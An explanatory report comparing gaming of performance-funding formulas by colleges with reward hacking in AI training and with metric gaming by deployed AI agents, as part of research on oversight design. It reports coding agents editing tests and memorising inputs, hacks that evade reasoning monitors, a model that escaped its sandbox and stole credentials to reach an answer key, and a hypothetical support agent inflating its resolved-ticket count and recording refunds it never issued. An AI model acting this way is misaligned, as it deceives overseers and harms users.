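In *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (2004), the economists Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke studied whether agencies' choices about what to report and when were only an accounting trick or also took staff time and other resources away from useful work. They found that this gaming undermined the program's true goal, so some of the harm fell on the trainees.

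Colleges have less freedom over dates, since a graduation is a public event and students want their diplomas. But a college can still decide when to process a late degree or look for forgotten ones. Shifting dates this way would gain little in Tennessee, because its formula averages three years of results and moving a degree by one year leaves most of the averages unchanged. The risk is greater in Florida, which uses a single year of data. A university there can lose money if its score slips, so moving a few results from one year to another could be valuable. Nothing in the audits suggests that universities have done this.

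### A test for distortion

Overseers usually can't see gaming directly, so Courty and Marschke, in *A General Test of Gaming*, propose comparing how closely a measure tracks the true goal before and after money depends on it. They take a drop in the correlation as a sign of gaming. Their data from a public organization were consistent with the idea.

A simple model illustrates why this could work. Suppose each college's score is the sum of three unrelated parts: what it really achieves for students (G), luck (L) and what it gains by gaming (D). The correlation between the score and the real achievement is then

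correlation = √[var(G) / (var(G) + var(L) + var(D))]

where var is the variance, or how much each part differs between colleges. If G and L both have a variance of 1 and nobody games, the correlation is √(1/2), or 0.71. If some colleges then game much more than others, so that D has a variance of 2, it falls to √(1/4), or 0.5.

The test misses gaming that every college does equally. If they all make their degrees easier by the same amount, every score rises but D has no variance, so the correlation stays at 0.71. The test can also give a false alarm. If the payments help the weakest colleges catch up, and the variance of G falls from 1 to 0.5, the correlation drops to 0.58 although nobody has gamed anything. An overseer should therefore treat a fall in the correlation as a reason to investigate, and check whether colleges have become more alike.

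The test also needs an independent measure of the goal, such as scores on an outside examination, from before the payments began. States seldom plan for this, but Florida still could. Its board approved a revised formula in November 2025 and is calculating scores under both versions in 2026, while only the old one affects funding. The new one is due to determine payments from 2027–28. If the state also collected outside evidence of learning now, it could later test whether the new measures had become less informative. However, universities already know that the new measures will affect their funding, so some may have started to adjust.

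Italian research offers a rough parallel. Since 2011, scientists there have had to pass thresholds based partly on citations to qualify for promotion, and self-citations count. Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019), in *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*, measured the share of citations to each country's papers that came from the same country. Italy's share rose by 8.29 percentage points between 2008 and 2016, against an average of 3.98 for the 11 countries they compared. In the previous eight years Italy had been close to the average. International collaboration can also raise this share, but Baccini and his coauthors think the pattern strongly suggests that researchers were citing themselves and one another strategically, which also involves no false reporting.

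### When to change the formula

Some revision of the formula is unavoidable. Florida counts graduates who earn above a threshold, which rose from $25,000 to $40,000 between the 2019 and 2026 audits. If the threshold had stayed the same, ordinary wage growth would have made it easier to meet each year. States also need to close loopholes, and closing them quickly gives colleges less time to exploit them.

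But frequent changes to the formula can harm good responses more than bad ones. Suppose better advising costs a college $500,000 now and brings in an extra $200,000 a year from the fourth year on. Making a degree easier costs $100,000 in meetings and brings in $200,000 a year from the first. If the state rewrites the formula after five years and ends both payments, the college gets only $400,000 for the advising and loses $100,000. If the formula lasts eight years, the college gets $1 million. The easier degree pays for itself within a year in either case.

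A state can largely avoid this problem by closing particular loopholes and keeping the payment for a degree steady. Tennessee comes closest to doing so. It reviews its formula every five years, so colleges know when a large change may come, and it makes smaller fixes in between. For example, it ended the double credit for associate and bachelor's degrees in 2022–23, partway through the 2020–25 version of the formula. Colleges that had been earning that credit lost it, but the change didn't make advising less worthwhile.

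Ohio's changes were larger and faster. The state revised its formula in 2013, four years after the move to base funding, while Lahr and colleagues were still interviewing staff. A dean at one community college had already worked out that the college could do better under the new rules if it "weeded the students out" who had no plan to finish. A revision can therefore lead colleges to look for new ways to raise the count even as it closes off old ones.

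Revising a formula can be unfair to colleges that planned ahead, as in Florida. In 2018 the legislature replaced the six-year graduation rate with a four-year rate. The new rate first applied to students who had entered in 2014, and universities had advised them under the older measure for most of their time in college. A state can give notice by applying a new measure only to students who enter after the change, but it must then wait four years for the first result.

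An overseer that can change a benchmark after seeing each college's results can also choose the winners. A 2019 Florida Senate bill proposed to forbid this by requiring the benchmarks and measures to be set before the board received the universities' data. Another bill, before the Florida Legislature in 2026, would revise the graduation measure again.

### What oversight costs

Lahr and colleagues counted how many of their 222 interviewees mentioned the costs of living under these formulas.

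| Cost | Community colleges | Universities | Total | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance work | 11 | 9 | 20 | 9% |
| Less cooperation between institutions | 7 | 7 | 14 | 6% |
| Lower morale | 7 | 4 | 11 | 5% |

These numbers are far below the 68 who mentioned tighter admissions. Compliance costs may be larger than the count suggests, because a few specialists handle most of this work and the researchers sought only one director of institutional research at each college. In Florida, the audit work at both FIU and UWF ran from September to January, in addition to preparing files year-round. But even if each of the 12 universities spent $500,000 a year on these checks, the total would be less than 1 percent of the money Florida distributes.

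Lost cooperation is harder to measure. A shared pool discourages colleges from telling one another what works, but the interviews only partly fit this explanation. Nobody in Ohio reported less cooperation, although the stakes there were about as high as in Tennessee. Some sharing also continues when universities compete. Florida Atlantic's auditors, for example, read the other universities' audit reports before doing their own.

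Morale could matter more than its 11 mentions suggest if discouraged staff neglect the work that no one measures.

### Oversight designs and their evidence

Premiums are the only design below that researchers have repeatedly tested against comparison groups of colleges. For most of the others, the evidence that a problem exists is better than the evidence that the design fixes it.

| Oversight design | Failure it addresses | Evidence that it helped |
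|---|---|---|
| Premiums for students less likely to finish | Selective admission | Mixed, with mostly null results in later studies |
| Baselines that allow for students' backgrounds | Selective admission | Arithmetic only |
| Weights by length, with a test of value | Credential substitution | Arithmetic only |
| Outside tests and licensing examinations | Lowered standards | Weak; interviews in three states were inconclusive |
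| Yearly data audits | Errors and false reports | Fair for errors, which became rarer in Florida; unknown for false reports |
| Outside records and reviews of change logs | False entries in a college's own system | Untested |
| Fixed reporting dates, or averages over several years | Strategic timing | Untested, though the problem is well documented in job training |
| Comparing the measure with the goal before and after payment | Gaming that differs between colleges | Some success at detecting gaming in a public organization; apparently untried on state college formulas |
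| Trial run of a new formula without money | Faulty definitions and weights | Untested; Florida is running one in 2026 |
| Scheduled reviews with targeted repairs | Loopholes that colleges have found | Weak; Tennessee closed several, but without a comparison group |

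## Applying the findings to the design of AI rewards

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning. The system attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behavior more likely. For a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software, the grader is often a set of tests that the finished program has to pass. Passing the tests is a proxy for working software, just as a degree is a proxy for education.

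Colleges and AI systems are both rewarded on a proxy, and both find easy ways to raise it. This suggests safeguards that helped with colleges should also help with AI systems, but each step of the argument needs checking because a college and a coding agent have little else in common.

### Paying a college and training a model

People at a college decide how to respond to the money it receives, whereas an AI training algorithm uses a numerical reward to change the system directly. The system doesn't have to want the reward or even represent it. Suppose a coding agent makes 16 attempts at a task, and only one passes, because the agent altered the tests. Training then makes whatever produced that attempt more likely, even though nobody chose to reinforce it.

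Complex formulas and the distance between the state's payment and the classroom probably protected colleges, but neither protection exists in AI training. Training works whether or not anyone understands the formula, and the reward acts directly on whatever produced the behavior. If confusion and distance explain why so many colleges barely responded, those null results are weak evidence about AI.

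Developers designing AI rewards also have advantages that no state has. They can record every attempt a model makes, repair a faulty grader overnight, and restart training from a saved copy if something goes wrong. They also face no lobbying from the coding agent they train, whereas Tennessee's colleges helped write their own funding formula.

### What counts as reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. A policy is a rule for what an agent does in each situation, and J is the average total reward that a policy earns. A proxy and a goal are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

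J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) but J_goal(π′) < J_goal(π)

In other words, a change from π to π′ raises the proxy and harms the goal.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic and bedroom, no change in which rooms are cleaned can raise the proxy while lowering the total value to the owner. If it counts only the attic, the robot scores higher for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer those two clean. A college formula that counts a certificate and an associate degree equally has the same problem. If a degree is worth five certificates, a college that awards two certificates in place of one degree doubles its count but loses three fifths of the value.

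Skalse and colleagues then proved that unhackable proxies are very rare. If an agent can mix its actions in any proportion, its total reward is a weighted sum of how often it does each thing, and two sums with different weights always rank some pair of policies differently. The proxy is therefore unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the goal does, or if one of the two ranks all policies equally. When the agent has only a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies exist under a technical condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds to the original theorem.

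But this definition covers any hacking that could happen, however unlikely, so nearly every college formula is hackable under it, including those that changed nothing. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposed a definition closer to practice. It starts from a base policy, the behavior before anyone optimizes the proxy. A reasonable proxy correlates with the goal under the base policy, and reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy serves the goal less well than the base policy did.

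By that standard, much of what colleges did would not count as reward hacking. A university that became slightly more selective would have hacked its reward only if the state ended up with less education than before, and no study has measured that.

One of Laidlaw and colleagues' examples closely resembles selective admission, because an average rose when difficult cases were kept out. In a traffic simulator, they rewarded a few self-driving cars for the average speed of all vehicles. The cars learned to block the highway's on-ramps, which sped up traffic on the highway but left drivers on the ramps waiting indefinitely. Skalse and colleagues mention the reverse, in which universities rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective and improve their ratings.

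### How true quality rises and then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a proxy can be optimized before it stops tracking the real goal. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, which predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Because human judgments are expensive, Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments, optimized answers against the smaller models, and scored the results with the gold model.

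They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is a measure of how far the system's behavior has moved from its starting point. Let d be its square root. The simplest way to optimize is to generate n answers and keep the one that the proxy scores highest, for which the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The true gain then followed

true gain = d × (α − β × d)

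where α is the initial rate of improvement and β is how quickly it decays. If we set α = 1 and β = 0.25, which are invented values, the results are as follows.

| Answers to choose from | d | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| About 150 | 2 | 1.00 |
| About 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| About 24 million | 4 | 0 |

The answer the proxy picks from 22,000 is no better than the one it picks from six, although the proxy scores it much higher. The two-task model of a college showed the same pattern, with a small payment raising value and a large one destroying it. Gao and colleagues chose their formula using up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. With reinforcement learning, the second d in the formula becomes log d. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this version also fits methods that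 train on preferences without a separate reward model.

Random noise in the proxy can't explain the decline in true quality. If the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, then on average half of any gain in the proxy is real and half is luck, so quality still rises. For quality to fall, some answers must score well because of a flaw that the proxy misses. Similarly, a lucky year adds noise to a college's degree count, but an easier examination makes the count misleading because it raises the number of degrees by lowering the standard for earning one.

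A better proxy can take more optimization, but the improvement is slow. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(K, log M)

where K is the KL divergence that the designer allows and M is the number of human comparisons behind the reward model. With 1,000 comparisons, log M is 6.9, and allowing a divergence much above that risks overoptimization. With a million it is 13.8. A thousand times as much data thus raises the possible gain by only about 41 percent. The formula fitted their experiments closely, though these also used a large model in place of people.

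### Whether coding agents take the cheap route

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks with two sets of tests. The agents could see the first set, which tested each feature separately, but not the second, which combined the same features as a real user would. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests and did worse on the hidden ones. Among the worst runs, the gap between visible and hidden scores grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the program. One agent submitted a 2,900-line table of memorized test inputs in place of a working compiler.

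Not all of that gap is gaming. An agent may write a program whose parts don't work together because it can't do better, and weaker models had larger gaps, which fits this explanation. The visible score is misleading in both cases, but the remedies differ. A developer can train an incompetent agent further on the same tests, but should not do that with an agent that is gaming them.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined data that developers had already used for training. Of 873 recorded attempts, 19.4 percent passed their tests even though the code change behaved differently from the real fix on a case the task described. A model trained on such data learns from incorrect changes that were marked as correct.

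Some models are slower to start hacking their rewards. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, built to study how hacking emerges. Reinforcement learning produced less hacking than the researchers expected, perhaps because the Qwen 3 models they used tended not to carry a hack over from one problem to another. In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) got a small Qwen 3 model to hack often, but only after training it on 3,000 examples of hacking. Even then, there was little hacking in the first 50 steps of training, so a trial that ended there would have made the reward look safe. Hacking rose sharply at around step 72, and about two thirds of all attempts in the last ten steps were hacks.

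### Which way the differences cut

The problem is worse for AI because training is faster. A university waits years to see how a change in admissions affected its degree count, while Lu and colleagues' agent made 40,960 scored attempts in a single training run. If the agent found an exploit in one of every thousand attempts, it would do so about 40 times during the run, and training would reinforce the exploit each time.

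Other income also restrains colleges, because they have to satisfy students, accreditors and donors as well as the state. A coding agent trained only on tests has no other source of reward. Its earlier training on human writing may restrain it somewhat, since few people solve programming problems by rewriting the tests, but further training can erode that restraint.

The effect of professional norms is harder to judge. Braganza (2019), in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, offers a general theory that covers schools, hospitals, science and markets. It represents the proxy and the goal as two directions separated by an angle. A unit of effort aimed purely at the proxy advances the goal by the cosine of that angle, which is half a unit at 60 degrees, zero at 90 degrees and minus half a unit at 120 degrees. In Braganza's simulations, competitors adjust their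 effort, and the losers risk being replaced by copies of the winners. Corruption rises to a stable level that depends on how informative the proxy is and how much the competitors care about the goal for its own sake.

This would explain why many colleges did little harm, since professors who care about teaching limit it. It also predicts more harm from an agent that cares only about the proxy. The idea that copies of winners replace losers fits AI training better than higher education, where colleges seldom close.

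The theory is hard to test, however. If a high-stakes formula produces little corruption, a defender of the theory can reply that the proxy must have been good or the staff devoted, unless someone measured both beforehand. The word "inevitable" in the title is also stronger than a simulation can justify.

The easy routes were also relatively attractive because colleges often didn't know how to get more students to graduate. Coding agents are in a similar position on hard problems. Lu and colleagues found that early hacking emerged 2.4 times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, because genuine solutions to hard tasks are too rare to compete much with shortcuts.

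Most of these differences make hacking more likely in AI training than in colleges. If colleges exploited a measure, that is therefore a reason to expect AI systems to exploit a similar one, but if colleges did not exploit it, that is a much weaker reason to expect that AI systems will not.

The case for applying the college findings to AI is weakest for safeguards, because few have been shown to work on colleges. The college record mostly provides a list of places where a reward can fail and some remedies worth testing. AI researchers can test these remedies much faster than a state can.

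### Rewards nearer the goal

States moved from paying colleges for enrollment to paying them for degrees, and Texas went on to base funding on graduates' wages. The equivalent for a coding agent is to move from rewarding it for passing tests of separate features to rewarding it for passing tests of the whole program in use, and then for satisfying users.

Evidence from AI training supports this. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) compares ways of scoring web pages written by an AI agent. When a model judged the code and screenshots, the agent learned to raise its score by writing longer and longer code. When the judge operated the page in a live browser, the code stayed about the same length and the agent scored higher in testing.

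The team also used professional programmers' replies to a coding assistant as a reward, and reported a gain of 13.3 percentage points on one internal benchmark. This reward is closer to the goal but sparse, like graduates' wages. After the opening request, 76.6 percent of replies were neutral and only 3.5 percent were positive, because satisfied users mostly went on to their next request.

Tests added to close loopholes can introduce new errors. In the audit of training data, 61.9 percent of the tests that a language model wrote for this purpose also rejected the correct solution. A developer who adds such tests without checking them against known good answers will penalize correct work.

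Hidden tests are also less useful for some purposes than for others. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that hidden tests added very little to what a language model could detect by reading the agent's work. But that study mostly covered blatant cheating, such as editing the test files, while SpecBench's hidden tests also caught programs that were simply incomplete.

### Limited pressure

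A state can limit the pressure on colleges to raise their scores by tying only a small share of funding to performance. An AI developer can similarly limit how hard a system optimizes its reward by stopping training early or penalizing the system for moving too far from its original behavior.

Laidlaw and colleagues proved that a penalty of this kind can guarantee a minimum true gain. If r is the correlation between proxy and goal under the base policy, then

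true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

where χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the situations that the new policy reaches differ from the old ones, and both gains are in standard deviations. Suppose r is 0.8. If the proxy rises by 1.8 and χ² is 4, the goal must have improved by at least 0.75. If further training raises the proxy to 2.2 and χ² to 16, the bound falls to −0.25, so the goal may be worse off than at the start.

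They tested the penalty in five settings. The table gives the true reward, where higher is better. Each row has its own scale.

| Setting | Before optimization | Proxy alone | Proxy with χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

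Optimizing the proxy alone caused large losses in true reward in every case, and adding the penalty turned each loss into a gain. These gains are best cases, though, because the researchers report results for the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. A real designer can't observe the true reward and would have to guess the right strength.

Other results are less encouraging. Gao and colleagues found that an ordinary KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early and did not improve quality for a given amount of change in the model. In Lu and colleagues' coding experiment, the penalty delayed the sharp rise in hacking from step 72 to step 83, but by the end the agent was hacking as often as it did without the penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that resetting the penalty's reference point during training gave higher true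 quality at a similar proxy score, so how developers limit optimization pressure matters, as well as how much they limit it.

Limits on optimization pressure seem to work better when quality declines gradually than when the grader has a specific flaw that can be exploited. A model can alter a test with a few lines of code and turn a failing score into a perfect one, so a penalty on how much the model changes overall may be too small to prevent this. College funding has a similar weakness, because even a low payment per degree makes it worthwhile for a college to drop a requirement that nobody will defend.

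### Credit for difficult tasks

A formula that simply counts graduates rewards colleges for choosing easier students. A coding agent usually can't choose its tasks, and a common training method, group-relative policy optimization, already corrects for difficulty. It compares each attempt with other attempts at the same task:

credit = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

If 15 of 16 attempts at an easy task pass, each pass receives a credit of about 0.26, compared with about 3.9 for the only pass in 16 attempts at a hard task. This resembles paying a college for graduates above the number predicted from its students' backgrounds, so the AI practice is consistent with the arithmetic for colleges.

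The correction has a drawback that didn't appear in the college examples. If the one passing attempt at the hard task is a hack, it receives the largest possible credit. A bonus for hard tasks would make this worse.

It would also reward broken tasks. The Qwen Team found that tasks no attempt had solved were much more often faulty, with instructions only a few words long or tests unrelated to the request. A developer who wants to reward difficulty should therefore not infer it from the pass rate alone. States avoid this problem when they base premiums on a student's income or age, which they know before the student graduates or drops out.

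Developers can also select tasks the way colleges select students. In one run, Lu and colleagues removed every task on which a detector had flagged a hack, which eliminated 251 of the 256 tasks by step 55. The agent then hacked more than it did with no safeguard, and it did not solve more new problems.

### Weights by the worth of the work

A test suite gives the same reward for correcting a spelling mistake as for closing a security hole, much as some states paid the same for a short certificate as for an associate degree. The natural remedy is to weight tasks by importance, but the weights have to be roughly right. In Skalse and colleagues' cleaning example, equal weights are safe if the three rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2. They aren't safe if the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, because the robot then earns more reward for cleaning the other two rooms than for cleaning the kitchen, even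 though the kitchen is worth more than both together.

Weighting rewards by size may encourage padding, though it is tempting because size is easy to measure. In the web-page experiment, the agent padded its code once longer code earned more reward. Colleges have the same reason to pad their programs when the state pays them by the credit.

Several separate bonuses may be worse than a single weight. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey of training methods, warns that each component added to a reward gives the system something else to exploit. Bonuses can also interact. In Indiana's formula, the large payment for on-time graduation could outweigh the one for low-income graduates. A designer can check for such interactions before training by working out which behavior would earn the most from all the bonuses combined.

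### A grader the agent can't influence

A coding agent that can edit its own tests or read the expected answers has much the same power as a college that decides who passes. Lu and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of remedies, using the same small model in each run. They deliberately built various weaknesses into the graders, then checked every attempt against correct results that the agent never saw.

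| Safeguard during training | Attempts that were hacks | New problems solved within 8 tries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 21.7% |
| KL penalty | 30.5% | 22.5% |
| Penalty when a monitor objected to the agent's reasoning and code | 39.6% | 24.2% |
| Penalty based on what the program did when it ran | 0.14% | 38.3% |
| Ignoring attempts flagged on the same basis | 0.23% | 40.0% |
| Repairing the grader after each new hack | 0.06% | 46.7% |

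Repairing the graders worked best, but its advantage over ignoring flagged attempts was barely significant in a single comparison. The difference between the third and fourth rows is larger and more certain. A monitor that read the agent's explanations soon missed almost every hack, because training favored hacks with innocent-sounding reasons. Checking what the program did avoided this problem. A Florida auditor has a similar choice between relying on a university's explanation for a policy change and checking the records of what changed.

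The repairs worked best when they began early. In another run, the team began repairing graders only after the agent had learned to hack. Hacking on the repaired tasks fell from 88.3 percent to zero within two training steps, but at the end of the run the agent still hacked 85.7 percent of the time on new tasks with the old weaknesses.

Repairing tasks before training can also prevent most hacking. The researchers secured only 9 of 256 tasks when they fixed them one at a time, but 192 when they copied each successful fix to similar tasks, and hacking then stayed at 0.05 percent. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a similar precaution for training a large model, in which a dedicated "hack agent" searches each environment for leaks before the main model trains on it.

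Graders that score writing or conversation have no tests to repair, but developers can revise them similarly. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained models for counseling and creative writing in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. With a fixed reward model, the score kept rising while results on outside benchmarks eventually fell. When another model regularly checked for bad habits that the score rewarded and added penalties for them, training kept helping for longer. The Qwen Team argues more generally that no fixed reward stays effective as a system improves. Tennessee reviews its funding formula every five years, which would be far too slow for AI training.

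### Why the training record isn't enough

The Qwen Team's results show how easily a safeguard can look effective when it is also used to measure its own success. The team penalized suspicious behavior during training, and passes obtained by hacking fell from 28.57 percent of attempts to 0.56 percent, while passes without hacking rose from 40.22 to 60.53 percent. But the monitor used in training was also used to classify the passes. Much of the improvement is probably real, since the team kept updating the monitor to catch new tricks, but a system that had only learned to avoid the monitor would produce similar figures.

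*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proved that a record of which attempts passed a grader cannot show whether a rise in reward comes from more correct answers. Suppose that 40 of every 100 attempts pass at the start of training, and 36 of those are correct. Later, 60 pass and 30 of those are correct. The reward has risen by half, while the number of correct answers among the passes has fallen by a sixth. The record would be exactly the same if all 60 were correct, so no analysis of it can distinguish the two cases. More data from the same grader doesn't help.

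The solution is an independent measure, which states also need for colleges. Moya and colleagues audited some of the passing answers to see whether they were truly correct, and adjusted the training accordingly. In their experiments, even this partial auditing reduced hacks and increased correct answers. This evidence is stronger than the college record, because no one has run a comparable trial of outside tests for graduates.

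Audits of an AI agent have to be independent of its training reward. If a developer rewards the agent for passing an audit, the audit becomes part of the proxy, as Tennessee's general education tests did once the state paid colleges for the scores.

### When hacking spreads

Making its degrees easier doesn't make a college more likely to falsify its accounts, but AI systems may generalize from one kind of cheating to another. Lu and colleagues cite a November 2025 Anthropic study which found that reward hacking in training can lead to deception on other tasks.

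In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) tested this on a large scale at Anthropic. They trained a model on 80 real training environments that they knew were hackable. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked outside computer systems to get an answer key. It also gave advice on building biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader. Before this training, the model never made unauthorized attacks.

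The model seemed well behaved when no grader was visible and misbehavior would earn nothing. The researchers found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself or earn reward beyond the current task. That limits the danger, but it also means ordinary behavioral tests might not have revealed the problem.

A loophole in an AI's reward can do much more harm than the wrong answers it lets through. A state can reasonably tolerate a funding formula that overpays a few colleges, because the damage is roughly the amount overpaid. But an AI developer who tolerates a few hackable tasks may get a system that attacks other computers to pass a test.

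## Applying the findings to the monitoring of AI systems in use

An AI system can still respond to a target after its training ends. The company that runs it may state the target in the system's instructions, or try several versions of the system and keep the one that scores best. Whoever oversees the system must then find out whether a better score means better work, much as a state must when it pays colleges by results.

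Suppose a company uses an AI agent for customer support. Each request becomes a ticket, and the agent can answer the customer, issue a refund, transfer the ticket to a human employee or mark it resolved. The company judges the agent by the number of tickets it resolves and by its resolution rate, which is the share of tickets it resolves among those it doesn't transfer. Each of the four ways a college can award more degrees without improving its teaching has a counterpart here.

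### Four ways to resolve more tickets

Passing hard cases to people is an AI agent's counterpart to selective admission by colleges. Suppose 700 of 1,000 tickets are easy and 300 are hard, and the agent resolves 90 percent of the easy ones and 40 percent of the hard ones, for a total of 750, or 75 percent. If it transfers 200 of the hard tickets, it resolves 670 of the remaining 800, so its rate rises to 84 percent even though it resolves 80 fewer tickets. An agent should transfer cases it can't solve, but if human staff solve most of the transferred tickets in a minute with tools the agent also has, the transfers were probably needless.

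Splitting one problem into several easy ones resembles credential substitution. For example, if a customer was charged twice, the agent could open separate tickets to explain the bill, confirm the card number and issue the refund, and count three resolved tickets for one satisfied customer. If it failed to issue the refund, it would still count two resolved tickets.

An agent lowers the standard when it marks doubtful cases as resolved. Suppose it tells 200 customers how to restart a router and none of them replies. Perhaps 120 routers now work and 80 customers have given up. Marking all 200 cases as resolved counts 80 failures as successes. Some of those 80 customers will contact the company again, but others never will, so the company also has to call some of the people who didn't reply.

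Mislabeled records are the easiest of the four to catch. If the agent records a refund it never issued, the payment system has no matching entry. The agent may have made an honest mistake, for example because the payment tool failed without warning, but the customer is still missing the money.

| Failure | What to log | Comparison that reveals it | Likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing hard cases on | Every transfer, with the difficulty predicted from the customer's first message | Transfer rates for equally difficult tickets, before and after the target | A new product with faults the agent isn't allowed to fix |
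| Splitting problems | The customer, order and time for every ticket | Tickets per customer and order, before and after | Customers who really have several problems |
| Marking doubtful cases as resolved | The customer's last reply and any new contact within two weeks | Repeat contacts per 100 resolved tickets of the same kind | An outage that brings customers back with a new fault |
| Mislabeling records | The agent's entry and the payment system's own entry | A match of the two, record by record | Refunds that take a few days to appear |

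The company should start logging before it announces the target, so that it has a baseline. It should also expect some false alarms. If it checks four signals every week for each of 25 kinds of ticket, and each check has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, it will get about five a week even if the agent has done nothing wrong.

### How many tickets to audit

Logs can't show whether a customer's router works, so someone has to check a sample of tickets by hand. If a share p of the outcomes is false, the chance that a random sample of n tickets contains none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 2 percent false and a sample of 150, that chance is 0.98¹⁵⁰, or just under 5 percent, so the audit finds at least one false outcome about 95 percent of the time. In general, a 95 percent chance of finding one requires a sample of roughly 3/p tickets.

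| Share of outcomes that are false | Sample needed | Time at 10 minutes per ticket |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 5 hours |
| 2% | 149 | 25 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 50 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 499 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 4,993 hours |

By the same arithmetic, an overseer who finds nothing wrong in 150 tickets can conclude only that the false share is probably below 2 percent. At 100,000 tickets a month, almost 2,000 could still be false.

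Detecting a change takes far more work than finding a single case. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 2 to 3 percent, the company would have to check about 3,800 tickets before the rise and 3,800 after it.

These figures assume that the reviewers are always right. If they recognize only 60 percent of false outcomes, the sample of 149 has to grow to about 250. Wrongly rejecting sound tickets causes more trouble when cheating is rare. If reviewers reject 1 percent of sound tickets and 0.1 percent of all outcomes are false, a sample of 2,995 will contain about three false outcomes, and the reviewers will reject about 30 sound tickets.

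A company can avoid much of this work if it knows which kinds of outcomes are likely to be false. If 200 of 10,000 outcomes are false and all 200 are among the 1,000 refund disputes, a random sample of 14 disputes is enough for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. But if the company guesses wrong and the false outcomes are all elsewhere, it will find none of them even by checking a very large sample of refund disputes.

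The solution is to check the suspicious cases and a random sample of the rest. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used this design to count cheating by AI coding agents. A program flagged suspicious work, and language models then read every flagged case and a random 10 percent of the others, without knowing which experimental condition the work came from. At first only 78 percent of the flags were correct, but after a revision at least 99 percent were.

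The random sample lets the company estimate how many false outcomes the detector misses. Suppose the detector flags 300 of 10,000 tickets, and reviewers confirm that 240 of them are false outcomes. The reviewers also read a random 970 of the 9,700 unflagged tickets and find six more, which suggests about 60 among all the unflagged tickets. The detector has then caught roughly 240 of 300 false outcomes, or 80 percent. Without the random sample, the company would know only how often the flags were right.

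### A measure outside the reward

The company also needs an independent measure of whether customers get help. For example, people who don't work on the agent could call 150 randomly chosen customers two weeks after their tickets closed. If the resolution rate rises but the share of satisfied customers doesn't, the company has a reason to investigate.

Like the results of an audit during training, this measure should not be part of the agent's reward. If the company rewards the agent for satisfaction in these calls, the agent can raise its score by offering refunds that customers aren't owed, or by transferring angry customers so that their answers count against someone else. More generally, a system trained to pass a monitor's checks can learn to pass them while the misconduct continues, so passing is no longer good evidence of good behavior.

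Choosing between versions of the agent by their satisfaction scores puts a milder form of the same pressure on the measure. Suppose the company tries 20 sets of instructions that are all equally good, and sampling error moves each score by about 2 points. The highest of the 20 scores will be about 3.7 points too high on average. The company can keep the top-scoring instructions, but it should judge their quality by calls to new customers.

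The calls are useful only if the company acts on what it learns from them. When a result is bad, the safest response is usually to find and fix the flaw in the ordinary target.

### A firm that asked for twice as much code

The best evidence from real workplaces is about programmers who use AI. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a firm that sells customer-support software set its programmers a goal of doubling their output with AI within twelve months. The measure was merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the firm accepts into its software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 per month before the goal was set to 44.3 in April 2026, slightly more than double.

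Developers could have reached the goal by splitting their work into smaller pieces, so the researchers looked for signs of gaming:

- The count rose by only about 10 percent at the date of the goal. Most of the growth came later, as individual developers began to use AI and then used it more.
- The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell by nine percentage points.
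- New features and bug fixes increased faster than pull requests overall, so developers weren't filling the count with routine maintenance.
- Developers were active on about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain.

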